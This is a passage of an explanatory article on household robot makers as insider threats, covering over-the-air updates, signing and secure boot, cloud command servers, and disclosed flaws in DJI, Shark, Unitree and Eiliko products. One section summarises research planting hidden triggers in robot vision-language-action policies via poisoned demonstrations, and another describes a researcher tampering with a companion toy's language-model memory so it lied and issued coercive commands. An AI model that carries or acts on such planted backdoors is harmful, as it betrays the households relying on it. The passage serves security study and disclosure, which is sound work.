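# Makers' remote access to household robots: updates, telemetry and repair as an insider threat

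## When a household robot's maker counts as an insider

Household robots sense their surroundings and move about to do jobs in a home, such as vacuuming floors, mowing lawns, watching over an empty house or reminding an elderly person to take medicine. People tend to buy them as appliances that they will own outright, like a dishwasher. But many of these robots stay connected to their maker, meaning the company that built the robot or runs its software and servers, together with its staff and contractors. The maker may be able to use that connection to replace the robot's software, receive pictures of the rooms, log in to fix a fault, or stop the robot from working. The owner may not know that the connection exists. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a notice from a group of security researchers, describes an undocumented support tunnel (a connection through which a maker's staff can log in)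 that owners of Yarbo yard robots could not turn off in the settings.

Security specialists developed the term "insider", and practices for dealing with insiders, for employers worried about their own staff. Whether a robot's maker also counts as an insider depends on the definition, and the official definitions differ on points that matter in a home.

### The parts of a connected robot

A robot vacuum cleaner has sensors, such as cameras, bumpers and a laser rangefinder, and motors that turn its wheels and brushes. More capable robots also have motors that move arms and grippers. A small onboard computer reads the sensors and drives the motors. The owner gives instructions through a phone app, and on many models those instructions pass through the maker's servers even when the phone and robot are in the same room. Cerrudo and Apa (2017), in *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, treat all of this,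 including the servers, as one "robot ecosystem". Hashemi and Hung (2025), in *Comprehensive Guide to Home Robot Security*, recommend cloud computing because home robots have little computing power and energy to spare.

A robot's firmware is the stored software that runs its hardware. Anyone who can replace it can change how fast the wheels turn, when the camera records and what happens when the robot bumps into something. Some robots also contain a learned policy, a neural network trained to turn what the robot senses into movements, and a maker can replace this too.

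A signing key is a secret number that a maker uses to mark software as approved. The robot's computer checks for the mark before it installs anything and rejects software that lacks it. Cerrudo and Apa found robots on which this check was missing or easy to skip, so strangers could replace the firmware. Signing prevents that, but it doesn't restrain whoever holds the key, who is usually the maker.

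Telemetry is data that the robot sends to the maker about itself and its surroundings. It includes battery readings and error codes, as well as floor maps, sound and images.

### Access and misuse

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, broadly defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, vendors, repair persons and the people who develop an organization's products. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access or knowledge to harm the organization, whether through malice, carelessness or accident. The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies insider cases, uses a similar definition. Its *Insider Threat Overview* (Costa and Ditmore, 2022) includes "trusted business partners" among the insiders and harm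 to an organization's customers among the results.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives conflicting definitions of *insider*. One requires only authorized access. Another covers an "entity" that has such access and uses it "in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". A company could be an "entity", but the rest of that definition works badly for a home. A robot's maker would count as an insider only after it had misused its access, which is too late to start thinking about the threat. It is also unclear who granted the authorization. The owner may have done so by accepting the terms of service while setting up the robot. If the access comes through an undocumented support tunnel, however, the maker granted it to itself and could approve anything it did, so nothing would count as misuse.

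Defining an insider by access alone avoids both problems. An insider is someone with authorized access to a protected place or system, whether or not they misuse it. "Authorized" here means that the robot's software lets that party in. Whether the owner agreed is a separate question.

On this definition, a maker that can send new firmware to a robot is an insider in the home where the robot works, even if it only ever sends bug fixes. Calling the maker an insider threat takes further evidence. If CISA's word "potential" covered everyone with access, "insider" and "insider threat" would mean the same thing. It is more useful to ask how likely harm is and what could cause it, such as a grudge, a careless habit, a weak password or a plan that goes against the owner's interests. If harm is unlikely, the maker is an insider that poses little threat. That can change even if the maker's access doesn't,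 because companies get new managers, run out of money and suffer break-ins.

A household is not an organization in CISA's sense, but the idea of an insider still applies to it fairly well. The usual remedies do not transfer well. An employer can vet its staff, watch the logs and dismiss people. *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009) notes that a home has no trained system administrator.

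### Why people overlook the maker

CISA's guide describes malicious insiders with human motives. Some want to "get even" after missing a promotion or losing a job, some steal for money, and some let criminals recruit them. A robot vacuum has no grievances, no debts and no friends who might ask for a favor, so a family that replaces a cleaner or a night carer with a robot seems to have one fewer insider. This view has some merit, because a machine follows its program far more faithfully than people follow procedures.

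A robot's faithful execution of its program reassures the family only while the program stays the same. If the maker can replace the program, the robot will execute the new version just as faithfully. A carer whose employer orders her to photograph the bedrooms may refuse, resign or tell the family. A robot with new firmware will simply take the photographs, and the maker can update every robot of the same model in one night. People at the maker, whom the family will never meet, still have grudges, debts and friends that could influence what they install.

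A maker can harm its customers even though lawsuits and lost sales make deliberate cruelty by a company improbable. It could make a mistake, or a rogue employee or a thief with the company's passwords could misuse its access. The company may also make decisions that it does not regard as harm, such as collecting more data than before or charging for a function that used to be free.

Denning and colleagues note that people have a rough sense of the risks of vacuum cleaners, toasters and ovens, but have wrong preconceptions about household robots or nothing to compare them to. Experience with an ordinary toaster is a bad guide to the risk from a robot's maker, because the maker of a toaster cannot alter it after the sale.

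Some practitioners would now call the machine itself an insider. Rex Booth, head of security at the software company SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that the category includes "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". By the same reasoning, a robot with a camera that can move freely around the house would qualify. This extension is reasonable, but it leaves open who directs the machine, which is the larger part of the problem for a robot in a home.

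### How the concern arose

Denning and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Intel, ran early tests on household robots they had bought by October 2008. The Rovio was a $350 webcam on wheels, aimed at adults. The Spykee was a $300 toy "spy" robot with a camera, aimed at children. The RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid that cost about $250 and had gripping hands and an infrared remote control. Anyone who could reach a Rovio through a network could watch its video and hear its audio, even if the owner had set a password. To drive the Rovio or the Spykee, an attacker needed the owner's login. The researchers showed that an eavesdropper could obtain it under several ordinary conditions.

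The RoboSapien had hands but could not send pictures, so the team watched it through a second robot, a Rovio, while steering it through an infrared repeater. They had it lift a set of keys and got a clear image of them. Other researchers had shown how to cut copies of keys from such images, although this team did not cut any. The RoboSapien failed to open a door or light a match, so the physical danger in 2009 was modest.

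The attackers in this study are strangers and neighbors, and the maker is mentioned only in passing. The Spykee could report regularly to the product's website so that an owner away from home could find it, an early case of an owner relying on a company's server to reach a robot. The study's questions for designers include whether firmware upgrades could "introduce unintended, malicious robot behaviors".

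The phrase "insider threat" became associated with robots in March 2017, when the security firm IOActive (2017) announced nearly 50 flaws in robots and control software from six companies. The researchers, Cerrudo and Apa, wrote that a hacked robot can act as an insider threat in organizations, industries or homes. They could not obtain every robot and worked largely from apps, operating systems and firmware files, and they did not consider their work a deep audit. The flaws they counted are therefore weaknesses in software, many of which they never tested on a physical robot.

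Cerrudo and Apa call the robot the insider, and their attacker comes from outside. But their technical appendix ends with attacks that would go through the maker. UBTECH's Alpha 2 robot took commands from the cloud, so someone who broke into the company's service could take control of every Alpha 2 worldwide. Where a vendor kept the keys that pair robots with their controllers, the theft of those keys could expose thousands of robots at once. Cerrudo and Apa infer both risks from the design and report no such incident. Their inference is sound, but they don't dwell on the fact that the attacker would be taking over a power the maker already had.

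Hashemi and Hung searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found that research on home robot security was "both limited and fragmented", with privacy as the main concern. They also note that home robots have more advanced moving parts than other smart-home devices, which makes safety more important.

### Four questions about any channel

A channel is any route by which a maker can reach a robot or receive something from it, such as a software update, a relayed command, a support login, a telemetry stream, or a live human operator. Four questions help tell these channels apart.

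1. Does the maker have standing access?
2. Can it change what the robot does?
3. Can it act without the owner's consent each time?
4. Can the owner see the access and end it?

Standing access is access that continues without anyone at home having to grant it each time. A cleaner with a key has it, but a plumber who rings the bell and is let in for an hour does not. A robot's maker also has standing access if the robot connects to the maker's servers every time it starts up.

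Channels differ in how much they let a maker change what a robot does. A maker that only reads battery levels or watches the video changes nothing, but residents might mind the video more than anything else, so a "no" to this question does not make a channel harmless. Replacing the firmware is the strongest power because new firmware can change the answers to the other three questions. It can open another channel or remove the setting that used to close one.

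Consent given once, at set-up, covers everything the maker later decides to do. Asking each time seems better, but people put off prompts. CISA lists ignoring messages to install updates and security patches among its examples of negligence, and an owner who delays a repair for months leaves the robot vulnerable to strangers. A maker that can act alone therefore sometimes helps the owner. The owner's consent also doesn't amount to consent from everyone in the home. Denning and colleagues list children, guests and people with impairments among those who share a home with a robot, and few of them will ever see a prompt.

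The last question is whether the owner can see the access and end it. Among the 2009 robots, the Rovio made no sound when someone logged on and could send video from its dock, while the Spykee played chimes, although an intruder could quickly turn the volume down. In Dark Reading's *Hacked Robots Present a New Insider Threat*, Apa said it is very difficult to distinguish a hacked robot from one that hasn't been hacked. A switch in the settings to end the access helps only if it stays off and the robot still works afterwards. When asked how users could protect themselves, Cerrudo said "Pray" and added that he would unplug the robot when away at night.

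### Who is using the channel

Three actors can use the same channel. One is the company acting on policy. Managers decide to change a feature, gather a new kind of data or obey a government's order, and the staff carry it out. Because the company has authorized the action, it won't trigger any internal alarm.

Another case is an employee who abuses access that the job requires. Costa and Ditmore give an example from outside robotics, in which a computer technician with unrestricted access to all customers' systems used it to plant a virus directly on customer networks. The customers' own defenses made no difference because the technician was already past them.

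The remaining actor is an outsider who has taken over the maker's authority. Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, said in Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside firm's tunnel service and used it to modify data and programs on users' machines. John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, called the same weakness "intentional", which would make the company itself responsible for it.

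Such disputes are hard to settle from the robot's end because a valid login looks the same whoever uses it. Booth makes this point about workplaces, where malice, an honest mistake and a stolen account are very hard to tell apart when the credentials are legitimate.

The distinction between a rogue employee and the company itself matters most for remedies. Costa and Ditmore recommend that organizations split sensitive duties between people, give each person the least access the job needs, and monitor remote logins. These measures hinder a rogue employee or a thief who steals one person's password, but they don't bind the company, which wrote the rules and can suspend them. Protection against a company policy that the owner would reject has to come from something the company does not control, such as a law or a robot that installs nothing until its owner approves it.

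## How over-the-air updates change a robot's behavior

A maker usually changes how its robots behave after sale by sending an over-the-air update, which is new software that a robot receives through a network and installs without a technician's visit. The maker can also change some behavior from its own servers without altering the robot's software. Connected devices of all kinds update in much the same way. In *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues describe a general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They call an update mechanism a fundamental requirement for fixing security holes and note that it can also change settings and add functions. A maker can therefore use the mechanism that delivers repairs to send a robot any other change it chooses.

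### From the maker's computers to the robot

Suppose a maker wants its robot vacuums to drive closer to the furniture. Its engineers edit the program's source code. A computer called a build system then translates the code into instructions for the robot's processor and packs them into a file called a firmware image. According to the IETF, the image can hold code, settings and even an entire file system. People at the maker make all the decisions at this stage, and the owner sees none of it.

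The maker then signs the image with its private key. In a careful company, only a few people control the key and someone must approve each use, while in a careless one, any engineer might be able to sign. Owners can't tell which kind of company made their robot.

Next, the maker publishes the image on a download server and chooses which robots will get it, and when. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuums, sends out new software over a few weeks, which gives it a chance to stop a bad version before it reaches every home. The release notes are often the first part of this process that an owner could see, and they give little detail. iRobot's *Roomba® 100 / 1000 Series Software Release Notes* describe the version of August 18, 2026 as "Bug fixes and Stability Improvements", plus a fix for certain characters in Wi-Fi names and passwords. A change in how close the robot drives to a table leg might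 appear in such notes as a usability improvement, or not at all.

Makers differ in whether the robot or the owner starts an update. A Roomba updates itself when it is docked and online, although iRobot warns that a new version may take up to 24 hours to arrive. Downloading Dyson's app signs the owner up for automatic updates, which the robot installs when it is idle and docked, according to Dyson's *Software Download*. Dyson's *Viewing your robot's software information* describes a switch in the app that turns automatic updating off. Dreame, another maker of robot vacuums, shows the owner a version number and an update button, and offers automatic updating as an option. None of these arrangements lets the owner choose what is in the update. Dyson owners without Wi-Fi can install from a USB stick, but the file still comes from Dyson.

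Once the image has arrived, software already on the robot checks the signature and discards the image if the check fails. Otherwise the robot writes the image into spare storage. Many robots have two system partitions, which are areas of storage that each hold a complete copy of the system. The robot runs from partition A while it fills partition B, so a power cut halfway through leaves A intact. Most of the vacuums covered by Valetudo's *Firmware Updates* have this layout. (Valetudo is free software that lets people run a robot vacuum without its maker's cloud.)

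The robot then restarts, and the bootloader, a small program that runs before everything else, starts the copy in B. A Dyson robot displays an update screen during the installation. On a Roomba the installation takes about ten minutes. If the new copy repeatedly fails to start, the bootloader goes back to A. This automatic rollback works well against software that crashes, but the maker's engineers decide what counts as a failure, and a vacuum that starts properly but then scrapes against furniture would probably pass their tests.

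In all of this the owner has decided, at most, when the update happens.

### What a signature proves

To sign an image, the maker's computer first calculates its hash, a short string of digits that would almost certainly change if even one bit of the image changed. It then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. It calculates the hash of the image it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

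An earlier draft of the internet standards document, IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020), separates two results of this check. Authentication identifies who created the image, and integrity protection ensures that no third party has changed it. Neither shows what the software does. An image that makes a vacuum send pictures of the bedroom to the maker can carry just as valid a signature as one that fixes a wheel problem. The signature also wouldn't reveal that a thief had used the signing key, or that the maker had built a special version for one household.

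In the draft, the creator's identity can inform a further decision about whose software the device should accept. The manufacturer of a household robot usually makes that decision too, by installing only its own public key at the factory. It could instead design the robot to require the owner's signature as well.

The maker's approval doesn't guarantee quality either. On January 20, 2021, iRobot released version 3.12.8 for some of its vacuums. The *Roomba i Series Software Release Notes* list one new function, which let a robot start cleaning with a full bin, plus bug fixes and usability improvements. About five weeks later, owners were posting complaints that their robots seemed drunk. BBC News' *'Drunk' robot vacuums spark complaints from owners* described machines that spun around, bumped into furniture and left their docks at odd angles. One recharged five times while cleaning one room,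 for a total of eight minutes.

iRobot acknowledged problems with "a limited number" of its i7 and s9 models. It asked affected owners for their serial numbers so that it could remove the update, and said that a fix would take several weeks to reach everyone. Griffin (2021), in *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update*, pointed out that Roombas update themselves, so owners might not have known that they had new software. Some owners said that even going back to the old version did not cure the problem. The next version on iRobot's list is dated May 10, more than ten weeks after the complaints, and its notes mention robots that circled at random and took wavering paths. The notes for September 8 still include "Improvements to 'drunken behaviors'", though few robots may have had the problem by then.

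There is no sign that anyone at iRobot meant harm, and the harm was slight. But owners had not chosen the new version, and they could do very little about it because they needed iRobot to restore the old one. The request for serial numbers also indicates that iRobot could change the software on individual robots, so it could send one household different software from everyone else.

### Secure boot and downgrade protection

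Someone who can write directly to a robot's storage can bypass the update's signature check. Secure boot protects against this by checking the software every time the robot starts. It relies on a short program built permanently into the processor and a fingerprint of the maker's public key, burned into the chip at the factory. The built-in program checks the bootloader's signature before running it. The bootloader then checks the operating system, which may check the programs that drive the motors. If a check fails, the robot stops or starts in a recovery mode.

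An old version's signature normally stays valid, so a version with a well-known hole would still pass all these checks, and an attacker could install it to exploit the hole. Downgrade protection prevents this. The robot keeps a minimum version number in memory that can only count upward, and it rejects anything older. The maker raises the minimum after fixing a serious hole, but should wait until the new version has started properly. Otherwise, if the new version failed to start, the bootloader would reject the old copy in the other partition and the robot would have nothing left to run.

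Both protections work as well against an owner as against a thief. Owners don't have the signing key, so a robot with secure boot will not start software they have modified. If the maker has raised the minimum version, an owner who dislikes an update cannot return to a version below that minimum, even one the maker signed. In 2021, iRobot was able to return its customers to earlier software after a faulty update. A maker that had raised the minimum with that update would have had to build and sign a new release first.

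To install Valetudo, owners have to root the robot, which means getting full control of its operating system. A rooted robot can no longer take over-the-air updates directly from its maker. Valetudo describes this as intentional, because such an update would take the owner's control away again. Rooting can also become harder during the production run of a single model. According to Valetudo's *Supported Robots*, a Xiaomi V1 vacuum made before March 2020 can be rooted with only a laptop, but the owner of a newer one has to take it apart completely. The extra work would also slow down a stranger who had a few minutes alone with the robot, so it would be unfair to call every such obstacle an attack on owners. It still locks owners out, because only the maker has a key.

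### Robots that lack the checks

Leaving the checks out does not help owners. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested three consumer robots with an AI security agent. Apa, who co-wrote the 2017 IOActive study, is also on this team. They gave the agent only each product's name. It found the robot's network and wireless connections, looked for weaknesses and tested them where feasible, while a human operator guided the work and stepped in for safety. The agent helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours of total testing. The team estimates that experts would have needed about 33 hours. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, the company that develops the agent.

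Seventeen of the flaws were in the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot that holds itself to the glass by suction. It accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone in range, and its update service let them write firmware data without checking for a signature. The team confirmed this with harmless test data, which is weaker evidence than running altered firmware on the robot. The maker's genuine updates also traveled over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker between the robot's owner and the download server might have swapped the file. The Bluetooth link also accepted motor commands, and the researchers warn that someone nearby could use it to switch off the suction while the robot was on the glass.

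The Hypershell X, a motorized frame that helps its wearer walk, protected its updates only with a checksum, a number that shows whether a file was accidentally damaged in transit. A checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. When the team reported its findings, Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing reports of security flaws. The remaining robot, a Hookii lawnmower, gave anyone on its local network full control of its software, and information stored on it could be used to reach 267 connected mowers through the maker's server.

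In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found ten flaws in the Go2, a robot dog made by Unitree. They recorded its Bluetooth traffic, turned its phone app back into readable code, intercepted and altered messages to the maker's cloud, and probed the ports on the robot's body. Some of the flaws let a stranger pose as the owner's app, read the household's Wi-Fi password or register the robot to a different account. Another gave anyone on the same Wi-Fi network a login that let them alter the robot's software.

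The last of the ten, and the one most relevant to updates, is that anyone with a publicly available tool could copy all the software stored on the Go2 through a USB port and write an altered version back. The robot had no secure boot to stop the altered version from running. This takes physical access, but a repair shop or the previous owner of a second-hand robot would have had that. The researchers conclude that a legitimate owner cannot verify the state of the robot's software. This is true for nearly all owners, though an expert could copy the software out through the same USB port and compare it with a clean copy, if Unitree supplied one. Checking the version number in an app doesn't help, because altered software can be written to report any number.

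### The case for automatic updates

Security specialists mostly want robots and other connected devices to update without asking permission. The last draft of the internet standards document *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (IETF, 2021) states that such devices are expected to update without user involvement, while other computers are expected to take account of the user's preferences and consent. The reason it gives is that only automatic updates can fix security holes on a large scale. Treating connected devices differently from other computers suits a light bulb better than a robot that drives around the house with a camera, but the need to fix security holes on a large scale applies to both.

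Putting off a fix is more dangerous now that an AI agent can find dozens of flaws in an afternoon. Ken Munro, a security expert, asked in a BBC News interview about the Roomba trouble whether smart devices are "ever truly 'yours'", but he still advised people to accept updates in general.

This is a strong argument for installing security repairs automatically, but a much weaker one for other changes, and owners can seldom install the security repairs alone. Version 3.12.8 of the Roomba software packaged a new function with bug fixes, and the same package contained the fault that sent robots in circles. A maker that issued security repairs separately could install them at once and let owners decide about the rest, but it would have to build and test more versions.

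The argument also assumes that the maker will keep finding and fixing security holes. iRobot's release notes list the August 1, 2023 version as the final update for the i1 to i5 models. Hypershell did not welcome reports of its flaws. An update can also reintroduce an old hole, as Yarbo's did when they restored a shared password.

### Updates to learned policies

A reviewer can check a change to ordinary code by reading the lines that differ between the old and new versions. This doesn't work for a learned policy, because its behavior comes from weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large network has billions of weights, and a new round of training can slightly alter a great many of them. No single weight stands for "drive closer to the furniture", so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of the changes. Reviewers have to run the old and new policies on the same tasks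 and compare the results, so they learn only about the situations they thought to try.

A neural network with a backdoor switches to different behavior when it encounters a hidden trigger, which can be an object, phrase or situation. *StepTrigger* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks against legged robots, notes that these attacks may escape standard validation because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

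Several research teams have planted hidden triggers in vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Many of these attacks only make the robot fail at its task or freeze, but some make it carry out a different task the attacker chose. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a whole task, first in four models in simulation. These models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. The team replaced 1% of the demonstrations with poisoned ones, in which the arm picked up a particular object and put it on a plate, regardless of the instruction. They also adjusted the object's look, size and position so that the network would respond to it more strongly. With the object in view, the trained models carried out the planted task in 78.2% of runs on average.

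They then tried a real robot arm on four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl. For each task they used 200 ordinary demonstrations and two poisoned ones, with a blue cup as the trigger. With the cup on the table, the arm carried out the planted task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the cup, it succeeded at its assigned task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for an arm with an unpoisoned policy. That difference is too small for a reviewer to tell which policy was poisoned. A tester could run a thousand more trials without discovering the trigger if none of them included a blue cup.

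*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, using an object and a phrase in the instruction together as the trigger. The attack produced the planted sequence of movements in 58.4% of simulated runs across three models. Its success rate fell to 28% on the most varied set of simulated tasks, which the researchers attributed to the small number of demonstrations for each task. On a real arm, the attack worked half the time, and the arm completed its normal task in 60% of trials without the trigger.

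Both teams used research arms in laboratories, and neither attacked a product on sale. The higher success rate in the 2026 experiment also depended on full access to the model and its training. Older methods, which only mixed poisoned demonstrations into the training data, succeeded at most 15.5% of the time when Huang and colleagues tried them at the same 1%. The maker's engineers would have full access, but an outsider rarely would, so the experiment is better evidence about rogue employees, or about a company acting on policy, than about strangers who slip bad data into a training set.

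Removing a trigger after training is difficult. When Huang and colleagues retrained one poisoned model on clean demonstrations in simulation, the planted task still succeeded in 73.4% of triggered runs, down from 86.4%, and normal performance fell by five percentage points. Li and colleagues tried to block the attack while the robot was working. Adding noise to the camera images did not help, and a language model that screened the instructions stopped only some of the attacks. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction stopped all of them, but it also stopped the robot from doing any of its normal tasks.

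## Cloud servers that send robots commands and settings

An over-the-air update leaves new software on the robot, which an expert could in principle copy and inspect. A maker can also change what a robot does without changing its firmware, by sending it a command or a new setting. These messages go through a command server, a computer the maker uses to relay them to its robots.

### How a tap in the app reaches the robot

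When an owner at work taps "clean the kitchen" in a phone app, the command reaches the robot through a command server. Home routers normally block connections that start outside the home, so the robot opens a connection to the server when it starts up, the phone opens another, and the server passes messages between the two. Other functions use the same route. Shark's robot vacuums depend on Amazon's cloud for mapping and scheduling as well as remote control, according to CyberInsider.

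Many makers use MQTT, a messaging standard for small connected devices. Every MQTT message is labeled with a topic. One topic might be for commands to the robot with a certain serial number, and another for that robot's battery readings. A server program called a broker delivers each message to every device that has subscribed to its topic. The robot subscribes to its command topic to receive commands from the owner's app, and the app subscribes to the battery topic to receive the robot's readings.

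The broker should make two checks before it delivers any message. Authentication establishes who is connecting, usually from a certificate on the robot or a token (a string of characters that the server issues at login). Authorization determines which topics that person or device may use. If the broker skips authorization, any authenticated person or device can use every topic, including those for other people's robots.

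The server can also keep a document for each robot, containing the robot's settings and any waiting commands. Amazon calls this document a shadow. If an owner changes the cleaning schedule while the robot is switched off, the robot gets the new schedule from its shadow when it reconnects.

The maker writes the authorization rules. It might let an owner's account command one robot, a support worker's account a few thousand, and an engineer's account all of them. Unless the maker designed the robot to check for the owner's signature, the robot can't verify who sent a command, because every message reaches it from the same server. Anyone who can rewrite or bypass the rules can therefore control the whole fleet.

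### Rewriting a toy's memory from a distance

Eiliko is a small companion robot made by Energize Lab. It connects to Wi-Fi and holds conversations using a large language model, a neural network that generates text. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge, a technology news site, with the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal. Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, as well as the profiles the company's service had compiled from those conversations, more than 31,000 of them about children.

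The Verge tested whether this worked on a new customer. A reporter bought an Eiliko in August 2026 and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Within minutes, Azdoufal had a complete transcript. It included the toy's reply, "Your secrets are safe with me," when the reporter asked whether it shared what it heard.

Azdoufal then changed the toy's stored memory and the way its language model responded. The toy began calling the reporter Martha, said that a car crash had killed the reporter's parents, and insisted that the Earth is flat. When the reporter brought up what a teacher had said, the toy replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself.

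Some safeguards worked. When the reporter asked about getting into a stranger's car, the toy warned against it. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said only that it was still learning about the topic. But the safeguards didn't stop someone with access to the toy's memory from turning it against the person talking to it. In a later test, Azdoufal had the reporter reconnect the toy to the internet, and it then issued sexually explicit, coercive commands.

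Azdoufal changed only one robot. He said an attacker could make similar changes to the entire fleet at once, which is plausible given how much he could read, but he rightly did not try it. The published account describes no new firmware, so an owner who checked the version number would probably have found nothing unusual, and there would have been no release notes.

The same access would let Energize Lab correct a harmful answer in every toy within minutes, which is an advantage in a product that talks to children. An owner could not easily tell a correction from tampering, since both would appear only as a change in what the toy says.

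### Three failures of authorization

Earlier in 2026, Azdoufal had bought a Romo, a robot vacuum from the drone company DJI, and wanted to drive it with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the token that proved he owned the robot. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 other robots, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. exde601e's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026) quotes the Verge reporter's account of watching a live demonstration in which the robots sent in their serial numbers every three seconds.

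DJI had encrypted the messages in transit, but that doesn't protect them from someone the server accepts as a legitimate recipient. DroneXL (2026) attributes the flaw to a broker with no topic permissions. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls it a "backend validation issue" and says the company discovered it in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. The post also lists three security certifications for the Romo. If the Romo already had them when Azdoufal connected his controller, the assessors had missed a server flaw that gave one customer access to robots in thousands of homes.

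The Shark flaw began with a certificate. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 took apart his own Shark vacuum and copied the certificate with which it identifies itself to Amazon's cloud. SharkNinja, the maker, should have limited that certificate to one robot's topics. Instead it worked for any Shark device in the same Amazon region, as Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains. (A region is an area where Amazon clusters its data centers, and there are 39 worldwide.)

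The certificate allowed more serious attacks than starting a stranger's vacuum at night. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, each robot's shadow had a field for commands, and a program on the robot ran almost any short command it received there, with full control of the operating system. This gave an attacker about as much power as replacing the firmware would. The commands needed no signature, so a signature check on updates would not have stopped them.

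In 24 hours of watching one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of those devices, 673,816 (44%) replied to a probe in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. He took control only of vacuums he had bought, using the certificate from one to run commands on another and watch video from its camera. He thought a very large number of devices were vulnerable but wrote that the exact figure was difficult to estimate.

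SharkNinja was slow to fix the flaw. The researcher reported it on March 1 and published it on July 13, after the company had missed its own deadline. The company released a fix a week later. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a professional security tester, who calls the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes Olivier Laflamme's UniBLEed research on Unitree's G1 EDU, a humanoid robot found mainly in laboratories and universities. Each robot has a secret key that unlocks its Bluetooth controls, and it would send this key in encrypted form to anyone nearby. Only Unitree could decrypt the key, but its server did so for any logged-in customer without checking whether that customer owned the robot.

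Laflamme used the key and flaws in the firmware to take full control of the computer that moves the robot. A hijacked G1 could attack other G1s within Bluetooth range, although he tried this with only two robots in one room. He warns that an intruder could disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds.

| Product and date of disclosure | Robots reachable | Functions exposed | Cause | Fix |
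|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo, February 2026 | Nearly 7,000, in 24 countries | Live video, microphones, floor plans, status data | Servers accepted one owner's token for other people's robots | Two automatic updates, on February 8 and 10 |
| Shark vacuums, July 2026 | Unknown; 673,816 devices replied to a probe in one region, but the researcher controlled only his own | Commands with full control of the robot, stored maps, Wi-Fi passwords, and video on models with a camera | Each certificate covered every Shark device in its region | Change to the cloud rules on July 20 |
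| Unitree G1 EDU, August 2026 | Robots within Bluetooth range; two tested | The robot's secret key and, through further flaws, its movement, cameras and speakers | Key service did not check who owned the robot | Ownership check in July; new firmware on September 1, which Laflamme has not tested |

All three makers could repair the faulty permissions on their own servers, without any work by owners. This is an advantage of central servers, because a fix reaches even owners who ignore update prompts. But someone who obtained a G1's key before July could still use it after the ownership check was in place, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

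Laflamme's attack had to start near the robot, but another team had already shown a way into the G1 through the internet. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented at the 39C3 hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They could run commands with full control, watch its camera and use its speaker. According to heise online's *39C3*, they estimated that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 of these robots, though many may have been offline. The team also unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on its consumer models, which was useful to owners.

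### How common such flaws are

Four well-publicized cases can't show how often command servers fail. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database that gives a broader but still limited picture of robot security. It covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to November 16.

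Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) described weaknesses an attacker could use through a network or from nearby, for instance by Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. In 167 of the database's 255 records about robots (65.5%), an attacker on a network needed no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but this is its own assessment, not a count of injuries or attacks.

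These are percentages of published flaws, so they are a poor guide to the percentage of robots at risk. A flaw gets into the database only if someone looks for it and discloses it, and researchers may prefer remote attacks because they are more impressive and easier to repeat. One record can also cover a single laboratory robot or a million vacuums. VicOne, a security company, helped build the database, and the group's CTFtime description lists VicOne researchers as the organizers of its hacking event. A security company benefits when robots look unsafe, so readers have reason to want the selection rules in detail, but that interest doesn't justify dismissing the counts.

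Flaws in command servers may also be underrepresented. Security researchers usually track a flaw by its CVE number, which identifies its entry in a public catalog, and companies don't always think a mistake on their own servers deserves one. According to tokay0, SharkNinja questioned whether the Shark flaw deserved a CVE number. A maker that finds such a mistake first can fix it without telling anybody.

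### Borrowed powers

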